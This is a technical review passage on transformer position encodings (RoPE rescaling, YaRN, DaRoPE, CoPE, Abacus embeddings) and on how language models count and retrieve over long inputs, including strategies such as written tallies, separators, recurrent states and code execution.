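Models with RoPE need another approach because their slowest-rotating pairs of coordinates don't complete a turn within the training length, so longer inputs rotate them to angles not seen in training. *Position interpolation* scales all indices down to fit the original range. For a window extended from *L* to *L′* tokens, the token at index *m* gets the position *mL/L′*. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) reports that this works for LLaMA models after minimal further training. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), the method extended the context windows of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters from 2,048 to as many as 32,768 tokens in a few hundred training steps.

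This extension divides every index by 16, which blurs neighbouring tokens. The fastest pair used to turn by 1 radian per token and now turns by 1/16. The similarity gap between a token and its neighbour in that pair is

$$1-\cos(1)=0.46\quad\text{before, and}\quad 1-\cos(1/16)=0.002\quad\text{after.}$$

If a head multiplies this similarity by 10 before the softmax, the neighbour's weight rises from 1% to 98% of the correct token's weight. The head would have to multiply by about 2,350 to bring it back to 1%.

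The head also attends to the wrong position. If it learned to attend one token back, its score peaks where the keys are rotated by one token's angle, which after interpolation corresponds to 16 tokens back. Further training can correct this offset, but it must also restore the lost precision, perhaps with larger weights or order information from the causal mask.

Two later methods leave the fastest rotations almost unchanged. NTK-aware scaling changes the constant in RoPE's frequencies, so that the fastest pair keeps its speed and the slowest turns *s* times more slowly, where *s* = *L′/L*. YaRN, which *YaRN* (2023) introduced, multiplies the frequency of each pair by

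$$\gamma=(1-\kappa)\,\frac1s+\kappa,$$

where κ is near 1 for fast pairs and near 0 for slow ones. *PoSE* (2023), which trains models on inputs whose position indices skip ahead, describes YaRN as a mixture of the two earlier methods.

Gelberg and colleagues doubled the context window of Qwen2.5-0.5B with YaRN and compared the effect on two heads, one that attends by position and one that attends by content. The positional head kept almost the same average attention pattern, but the content head's attention moved to other tokens because it relies on the slow pairs, which YaRN slows further. They argue that no rescaling can avoid this, since the slow pairs must turn at least *s* times more slowly to stay within the angles seen in training.

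The same study also shows that stable perplexity does not guarantee reliable retrieval. Without further training, a model extended with YaRN maintained its perplexity on inputs of up to twice the training length. So did the original model when it received only the most recent part of the input. Neither could reliably retrieve information from the earlier part, which the original model never saw.

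### Removing the encoding after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues propose removing RoPE after most of the training. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on another 2 billion without it, keeping the input length the same. Its perplexity matched that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and it beat a model trained without position encoding (NoPE) from the start.

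They attribute NoPE's slower learning to the early stage of training. An untrained head without position information attends almost evenly, so it receives only weak gradients towards patterns such as "attend to the previous token". With RoPE, these gradients are stronger from the beginning.

The table gives the percentage of successful retrievals at twice the training length, with no training on longer inputs. The model had to retrieve values for several keys, the value for one key, or all values stored under one key.

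| Model | Several keys | One key | All values of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE removed late in training | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model pretrained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its original performance within 5 billion tokens of retraining. On a single-item retrieval test it then scored 74.9%, compared with 48.3% with YaRN. Llama 2 7B, retrained on 20 billion tokens, averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, versus 21.9 for the best rescaled version and 20.0 for the original.

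All of these tasks require the model to find information by content, and none tests whether it can find a token at a given offset or count exactly. Once the position encoding is removed, the model can get information about order only from the causal mask, and that signal fades with length. Removing the encoding helps the model use long text, but the effect on exact tracking is unknown.

NoPE alone does not guarantee good results on long text either. In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained NoPE models with up to 1 billion parameters from scratch on inputs of 4,096 tokens, and the models' perplexity rose sharply beyond that length. These models never had RoPE, so the result does not contradict Gelberg and colleagues, but it suggests that removing RoPE late matters as much as its absence.

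### Rotations that depend on content

Lévy and colleagues keep RoPE's fast pairs and change only the slow ones, those that complete less than one turn within the training length *L*. In their scheme, DaRoPE, the slow pairs no longer rotate by the token's index *m*. They use a coordinate that each head computes from the token's internal vector $x_m$,

$$c(x_m)=L\,\sigma\big(w\cdot x_m+\alpha\,\beta_m\big),\qquad \beta_m=\ln\frac{m+0.5}{L-m-0.5},$$

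where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *w* and α are trained. If *w* is zero and α is 1, the coordinate is *m* + 0.5 and the scheme is ordinary RoPE. With other values, related tokens can get similar coordinates even when they are far apart. In "the cat is a feline", for example, "cat" might get 1.0 and "feline" 1.1, although they are three places apart.

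The sigmoid keeps the coordinate between 0 and *L*, so the slow pairs never reach an angle outside the trained range. For positions past *L*, the implementation caps β so that the formula stays defined. The fast pairs still rotate with the index and encode exact local offsets.

Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, were tested on books of 16,384 tokens. From about the 8,000th token onwards, perplexity was about 19 with DaRoPE and above 450 with RoPE using the constant 500,000. HoPE, which simply stops the slow pairs from rotating, did as well as DaRoPE, so the stable perplexity does not depend on the content coordinates.

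The schemes differed more clearly in retrieval within the training length. In one test, a text gave a codeword for one topic, digressed for 2,048 tokens, and gave a different codeword for another topic just before a question about the first. DaRoPE chose the right codeword over the recent one 88.1% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best RoPE model. In another test, the model had to recall one of 256 key-value pairs in random order. DaRoPE was right 30.5% of the time, while no other scheme exceeded 7.25%. Shuffling the learned coordinates among the tokens removed most of the advantage, which shows that the model uses the coordinates.

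DaRoPE did not show a similar advantage on exact tasks. Averaged over 15 synthetic tasks within the training length, including retrieving a digit a stated number of places from the end, it was in the same leading group as ordinary RoPE. The tasks were scored by accuracy per token, which is more lenient than requiring a fully correct answer.

*Context-aware Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) makes the rotation speeds depend on the input, separately for each head, and reports lower perplexity than RoPE. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so this result doesn't show whether the model tracks positions exactly. The change might even make exact offsets harder to read, because an offset of one token no longer corresponds to the same rotation angle in every input.

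### Counting only selected tokens

Every scheme so far measures distance in tokens, even when the task concerns sentences or list items. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, let each head decide which tokens to count. Their scheme, CoPE, has three steps. First, the query of the current token *i* and the key of each earlier token *k* give a gate between 0 and 1,

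$$g_{ik}=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_k).$$

Next, the position of token *j*, as seen from token *i*, is the sum of the gates from *j* to *i*,

$$p_{ij}=\sum_{k=j}^{i}g_{ik}.$$

Finally, the head looks up a trained vector for that position and adds it to the key of token *j* before computing the attention score. For a fractional position, it takes a weighted average of the vectors for the two nearest whole numbers.

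Suppose the text is "It rained. We ran. She laughed" and the current token is "laughed". A head that counts sentences has gates close to 1 for full stops and close to 0 for everything else:

| Token | It | rained | . | We | ran | . | She | laughed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every token in the current sentence has position 0, every token in the previous one has position 1, and so on. A head that favours position 0 attends to the current sentence, whether it is "She laughed" or 30 words long. With a token-based encoding, the distance to the start of the current sentence varies.

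The same method can count occurrences. In "The red fox jumps over the gray fox", a head whose gates open only for "fox" gives "The" position 2 when computing attention from the final "fox", and 2 is the number of foxes so far. However, this number affects only the attention scores and is not added to the token's vector, so the model can use it to produce an answer only through the attention weights.

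Real gates are never exactly 0 or 1. With gates of 0.98 for full stops and 0.02 for other tokens, "We" gets the position 1.06 instead of 1, which makes little difference, but 50 ignored tokens would add a full position. To keep the total error from *n* ignored tokens below one half, each of their gates must stay below 1/(2*n). The sigmoid's input, the gate score, must then be below about −ln(2*n), or −6.9 for 500 tokens.

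Golovneva and colleagues explain why an ordinary relative encoding has trouble finding the last copy of an item. To prefer recent copies to older ones, an attention head must lower the score by some amount δ for each place further back, while a matching token gets a fixed bonus Δ for its content. Once the last copy is more than Δ/δ places back, a nearby token that doesn't match gets a higher score. With CoPE, the last copy has position 1 however far back it is, if the gates open only for copies.

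They tested this on three tasks with small models:

- **Recalling the last stored bit.** The input mixes instructions to store a bit, ignore a bit or recall the last stored one. When the test had more "ignore" instructions than training did, the error was 4.9% for CoPE, 20.3% for RoPE and 21.7% for learned absolute encodings.
- **Copying without blanks.** The model copies 256 symbols and skips the blanks among them. CoPE made no errors with 128, 256 or 512 blanks. RoPE had an error of 40.1% with the 256 blanks used in training and 100% with the other two numbers.
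- **Counting since a reset.** The model reports how often a variable has increased since the last reset to zero. With one variable, the error was 0.0% for CoPE and 1.1% for a learned relative encoding. With five variables, it was 7.4% and 22.4%.

These tasks require exact answers, so the evidence for exact tracking is stronger for CoPE than for the rescaling methods. But the tests only required counts that appeared in training. The copying task always has 256 symbols, so the source is always 256 counted symbols back, and the counting task never goes above 10. CoPE learned to ignore irrelevant tokens, but the tests don't show that it can count beyond its training range.

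On Wikipedia text, CoPE had a perplexity of 23.46, compared with 23.81 for the relative encoding and 24.87 for a learned table. Some heads in a trained model changed their attention at paragraph breaks or section titles, as would be expected if they were counting paragraphs or sections.

The main drawback is the extra computation. The gates depend on both the query and the key, so the model must compute a separate position for every pair of tokens. In Lévy and colleagues' speed test with 4,096 tokens, CoPE processed 4,300 tokens per second, compared with 61,700 for RoPE.

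### Numbering the digits of each number

In arithmetic, the kind of position that matters is known in advance, because adding two numbers requires matching digits with the same place value. In long numbers, the distance between those digits depends on the lengths of the numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal et al., 2024) gives each digit an extra learned vector, called an Abacus embedding, for its place within its own number.

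The numbers appear with the last digit first, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes:

| Token | 7 | 5 | + | 8 | 6 | = | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus number | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All the ones digits have position number 1 and all the tens digits have 2, so an attention head can find the digits to add by matching equal position numbers, however far apart the digits are.

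The vectors come from a learned table, which fails for rows that were not trained. McLeish and colleagues therefore start numbering the digits at a random value from 1 to 100 in each training batch, using the same value for every number, and start at 1 during testing. With 20-digit numbers, training covers rows up to 119.

The models were trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits. On longer additions of up to 100 digits, they got an average of 92.9% completely right, and reusing the same layers several times raised this to 99.1%. The models also worked on 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, while the best earlier result was two and a half times. This limit probably comes from the range of trained rows, since the method cannot label a digit beyond the last one.

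The gains on other tasks were less uniform. In multiplication, the models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, but those were the lengths used in training. In sorting lists of numbers, accuracy on longer numbers was 69% with Abacus embeddings and 55% with FIRE, a learned relative encoding. On longer lists, accuracy was 10% with Abacus embeddings and 21% with FIRE. Abacus embeddings restart at each number, so they encode a digit's position within its number but not the number's position in the list.

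Position coupling, which Hanseul Cho and colleagues published in 2024, uses the same idea but changes the ordinary position numbers instead of adding a second set. Digits with the same place value share one position number. Models trained this way on additions of up to 30 digits added numbers of up to 200 digits.

Both methods need someone to specify in advance which tokens belong together. McLeish and colleagues showed that combining Abacus embeddings with either RoPE or FIRE improves performance on addition, but they did not test models on ordinary language.

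### Schemes and tasks compared

The table summarizes the results for each scheme, including Chang and Bisk's for shifted positions and Singh and colleagues' for ALiBi. A dash marks a combination without a clear result. Almost none of the results concern retrieving a token by its index in a long input.

| Scheme | Offset | Index | Occurrence count | Arithmetic alignment | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
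| Shifted positions | – | last digit only | up to 10 copies | – | slightly better translation |
| Random integer positions | twin symbol half a string away, up to 100% | – | sorting almost perfect, parity at chance | 56–65% of binary digits | – |
| Random Float Sampling | copying at twice the length, about 80% | – | – | – | small gain on questions |
| ALiBi | previous token only | – | – | – | good perplexity, almost no retrieval |
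| Position interpolation | blurred, by calculation | – | – | – | works after further training |
| YaRN | nearby pattern preserved | – | – | – | good perplexity, weaker retrieval |
| RoPE removed late | – | – | – | – | better retrieval |
| DaRoPE | – | – | – | – | good perplexity, better retrieval |
| CoPE | 256 selected tokens back | – | up to 10 | – | slightly better perplexity |
| Abacus embeddings | – | digit within a number | – | 20 digits trained, 120 tested | – |
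| Position coupling | – | – | – | 30 digits trained, 200 tested | – |

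## Markers, written-out steps, recurrence and tools

Users of a trained model can change the task instead of the position encoding. If a program numbers the input lines, the model can find a line by searching for its number instead of working out its index. If the prompt asks for a written tally, the model adds one at a time instead of producing one large count. Splitting the items into short groups keeps each count small. The model can also write code to do the counting, which is exact if the code receives the right input. A recurrent component, which carries a state from token to token, also avoids the position problem but requires training a new model.

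### Putting the index into the text

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, point out that a model has no direct access to token indices or token lengths, so it can only guess when a task asks for the character positions where a name begins and ends.

If a program writes "[37]" before the 37th line, the model can find the line by content, as it could with Ebrahimi and colleagues' random-word markers. Numbering also helps the model count from the end. To find the third-to-last item in a list numbered up to 60, it can write 60 − 2 = 58 and look for 58.

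According to Semin and colleagues, the main drawback of inserting numbers is that they interrupt the text and may make the model worse at the task. A marker on every word also makes the input much longer, and a search for "37" can match a 37 in the original text.

A model can also identify a passage by quoting it, but a quoted "the" may occur many times, and specifying which one requires counting again. It can also copy the whole text and put tags around the passage. The copy must be exact, and models tend to correct typos and capitalization. Even so, tagging was the most robust strategy across four tasks, including finding names and grammatical errors. Quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens.

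Markers also work in text that the model writes. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model put countdown markers into its output, so it can read the remaining length instead of estimating it.

### Sixty items counted in three ways

Suppose a prompt lists 60 different words and asks how many there are. A model that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers to count them, and 59 and 60 differ by less than 2%. A wrong answer may come from a wrong internal count or, as in the list experiments of Ait Hou and colleagues, from a correct count that fails to reach the output, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

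With a running tally, the model writes "apple 1, river 2, candle 3" and so on. The numbers are easy because each one follows the number just written, but for the words the model has to find the one after the last it copied, 60 times in a row. It can skip a word, repeat one, add one that isn't in the list or stop in the wrong place. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole tally is right 55% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 94%.

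With separators after every tenth word, the model writes six counts of ten and adds them up. It can miscount a group, overlook a separator or get the sum wrong. If it counts each group correctly 97% of the time, all six are right 83% of the time. Smaller groups are easier to count, but there are more of them. With one word per group, the method is the same as the running tally.

### Inside a written tally

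Shan and colleagues use the same reasoning for records hidden in a long passage. If the model misses each record with probability γ, it counts *N* records correctly with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^N\approx 1-N\gamma,$$

where γ depends on the length of the passage and the approximation holds for small *N*γ. A version with an extra constant failure rate explained 92% of the variation in accuracy at counts left out of the fit. They inferred γ from the final answers, so the fit does not show that the steps really fail independently.

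In passages of up to 20,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gave the right count 45% of the time without written reasoning and 97% with it. Just before the model writes each entry in its tally, certain attention heads attend mostly to the next record in the passage. Disabling these heads raised the error rate for the next entry by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads in the same layers. The model's internal vectors also separate the running counts much better in the tally than in the passage. Matching each vector to the nearest average gave the right count 98% of the time in the tally and 46% in the passage.

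To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers replaced the vectors of one entry with those of the next in tallies without written numbers. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and continued from there. It never skipped one when they put back the entry's own vectors. The vectors also contain the record's content, so the model may be keeping its place by the last record rather than by a number.

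The final answer depends on the tally. Once the tally was complete, blanking out the records in the passage left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, while blanking out the tally reduced it to 1%. So if the tally misses a record, the answer will usually be wrong too.

Small Transformers trained from scratch showed the same advantage. The task was to count up to ten occurrences of three target letters in 256 characters of shuffled Shakespeare. A model trained to list the occurrences before answering reached 95% accuracy, while one trained to answer directly reached 21%.

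### How written counting fails

In Yehudai and colleagues' example, Gemma 2 2B added an item that was not in the list. Long passages cause other failures. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 trials without reasoning but in only 14 with it. Of the 16 failures with reasoning, 12 reached the 4,096-token limit. Nine of those repeated phrases, and the other three kept listing things such as paragraph numbers or supposed records.

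A model that writes out its reasoning may still not go through the items one by one. Ait Hou and colleagues tested a Qwen model retrained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On lists of 3 to 15 common words, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B. It also tended to replace odd counts with even ones.

Identical items are the hardest to count because, once the model has written "a 17", nothing in the row distinguishes the 18th a from the others. In Dai and Fan's tests, reasoning brought no median gain but used a median of 224 times as many tokens. One model's capacity fell by 40% because it recounted the row in groups until it ran out of tokens.

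Their second task supports this explanation. The models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, which they can do by writing down where each object is after every swap. With reasoning, 12 of 13 models could follow more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6. The same models' counting capacity rose by a factor of 1.07.

Letters in a word are easier to count, because the word is short and the model can spell it out. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which explicit reasoning, rather than larger models or fine-tuning, reliably made models count letters correctly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* cites work that raised accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98% by combining written steps with one token per character.

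### Counting in parts

A row of identical items has no landmarks, and separators add them. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, tested models on lists that repeat one word, such as "apple, apple, apple". In half of the tests, vertical bars divided the list into parts of 6 to 9 items for small open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked either for the total alone or for written steps first. For divided lists, those steps were a count for each part. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct totals by list length.

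| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 | Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | GPT-4o, 51–60 | GPT-4o, 91–100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51–60 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, total only | 38 | 0 | 70 | 24 | 52 | 20 |
| Plain list, written steps | 45 | 0 | 58 | 26 | 95 | 60 |
| Divided list, total only | 20 | 1 | 37 | 11 | 82 | 79 |
| Divided list, written steps | 95 | 24 | 96 | 86 | 97 | 91 |

Only Gemini improved much with written steps alone, and bars alone often made results worse. Combining the two worked best for almost every model. One exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 75% on divided lists of 41 to 50 items when it gave only the total, but 52% when it also wrote out the steps.

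The internal count explains why adding bars alone does harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count restarts at every bar, and the last item and last comma of each part hold that part's count. Without written steps, the model must collect and add these counts in a single pass. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3 8B's errors and 13% of Qwen's were exactly the size of the largest part.

When the model writes the steps, attention heads in its middle and late layers copy each stored count into the written number. Other heads then read the written numbers to produce the total. Hasani and colleagues tested this by swapping internal vectors between two answers, one with the parts 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). When they exchanged the vectors for the second part, the totals became 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds the stored values.

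Most errors came from counting the parts. GPT-4o always correctly added the counts it had written, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 86% of the time. All the counts were right for 89% of GPT-4o's lists and 53% of Qwen's. With about four parts per list, this means GPT-4o counted a single part correctly about 97% of the time.

Hasani and colleagues argue that the method in principle removes any fixed limit on counting. But each extra part adds a chance of error, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% to 86% as the lists grew. The parts must also be small enough for the model to count reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on lists of up to 20 items, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 counted correctly only 78% of the time. At that rate, it would count all the parts of a six-part list correctly only 23% of the time.

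The researchers put the bars into the lists in advance. A program that can place a bar after every eighth item can also count the items. If the model has to insert the bars itself, it must copy the list without losing its place. The method is therefore most useful for text that already has landmarks, such as paragraphs or table rows.

### A recurrent state beside attention

A recurrent network counts by updating a state at each token, which is how Chang and Bisk's one-layer LSTM learned every counting task perfectly. *Rational Transductors* adds a small recurrent component to a Transformer and feeds its state into every layer. The state is a vector $h_t$ that each token multiplies by its own trained matrix,

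$$h_t=M_{x_t}h_{t-1}.$$

A model can count the ones in a bit string modulo 5 if its matrix for 0 leaves the state unchanged and its matrix for 1 rotates the state by 72 degrees, a fifth of a turn. After *k* ones, the state has turned by 72*k* degrees, so it always points in one of five directions, however long the input is. The model needs no position encoding.

The model was trained on 40-bit strings and was still about 99% accurate on 1,000-bit strings, 25 times the training length. The only baseline was the Transformer with a learned position table, which scored at chance because the table's rows for later positions were untrained. The result therefore does not show how a model with RoPE would compare.

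The result also requires a very precise rotation. A random string of 1,000 bits has about 500 ones, and any error in the angle adds up with each one. The total error must stay below 36 degrees for the final direction to be closer to the right one than to its neighbours, which allows about 0.07 degrees per rotation. At 40 bits, the limit is about 1.8 degrees. The construction forces the matrices to preserve the length of the state, but training has to find the angle. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic caused a small drift near 1,000 bits, which 64-bit arithmetic removed.

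The matrices can be multiplied in any grouping, so a parallel computer can process the sequence in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of its length. However, training then multiplies whole matrices instead of updating one vector. With a state of 16 numbers, combining two matrices takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with 256 for updating the state. In a speed test of the recurrent part alone, the parallel method was faster than step-by-step recurrence only on sequences longer than 512 tokens. The number of multiplications needed to combine two matrices grows with the cube of the state's size, so the design limits the state to between 4 and 32 numbers.

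The component also needs different kinds of matrices for different tasks. Counting modulo 5 used rotations, which keep the state's length fixed. This preserves the influence of earlier tokens, but it suits remainders better than totals that grow without limit. Adding long numbers used matrices that act like probabilities of moving between states, and a model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits added 1,000-digit numbers without error. For general text, the suggested setting shrinks the state by about 1% per token, so a token 1,000 places back retains only 0.004% of its influence. That works for following recent context but not for exact counting. All the experiments used small models on synthetic tasks, so they do not show whether the component helps a language model.

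### Code and the limits it leaves in place

A short program can count any list exactly, so the model only has to write the program. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* (2026) reports 54% accuracy on a binary counting task with a plain prompt and 52% with written reasoning. A majority vote over several answers reached 73%, and running code that the model wrote reached 100%. Accuracy at finding the longest substring of a given kind was 42% with either prompt and 100% with code.

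Code also helps when there are too many objects to list. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) asked models to count structures in diagrams, such as the spanning trees of a graph (the ways to connect all its points without a loop). On 392 problems, the main model got 63% right by reasoning and 93% by writing code, and every program finished within a minute. When a problem had a shortcut formula, 62% of the programs used it instead of listing the possibilities. When the model received the graph as text, accuracy with code rose to 96%, so some of the remaining errors came from reading the diagram.

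When a model uses a program to count, the weak point is getting the list into the program. If the program reads the list from a file, its length hardly matters. If the model has to type the list in, it can make copying errors. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call, and both made errors beyond a few hundred items. The models could copy longer rows than they could count, so using a tool this way raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

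Code gives the right number without improving the model's own ability to keep track of a quantity, and some tasks need that ability where no program can take over. To count the paragraphs in a contract that favour the buyer, for example, the model has to judge each paragraph, and code can only add up the judgements the model writes down. Dai and Fan warn that an agent that never writes down its running state will fail at a length that cannot be predicted from the size of its context window.

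This matters little to someone who needs a correct count, because a system that always calls a program to count is more reliable than one that counts unaided up to 300. The objection has force only if the hidden limit also affects tasks that cannot be handed to code. The best evidence that it does is a correlation with time horizons, which are estimates by the research organization METR of how long a task an AI agent can complete. After adjusting for general capability, models that counted further had longer time horizons, with a correlation of 0.74 over 24 models. Adding counting capacity to a general capability score raised the share of variation in time horizons explained from 81% to 90%, but the uncertainty range for this gain includes zero. Dai and Fan present the link as a hypothesis and do not claim that counting is necessary for long tasks.
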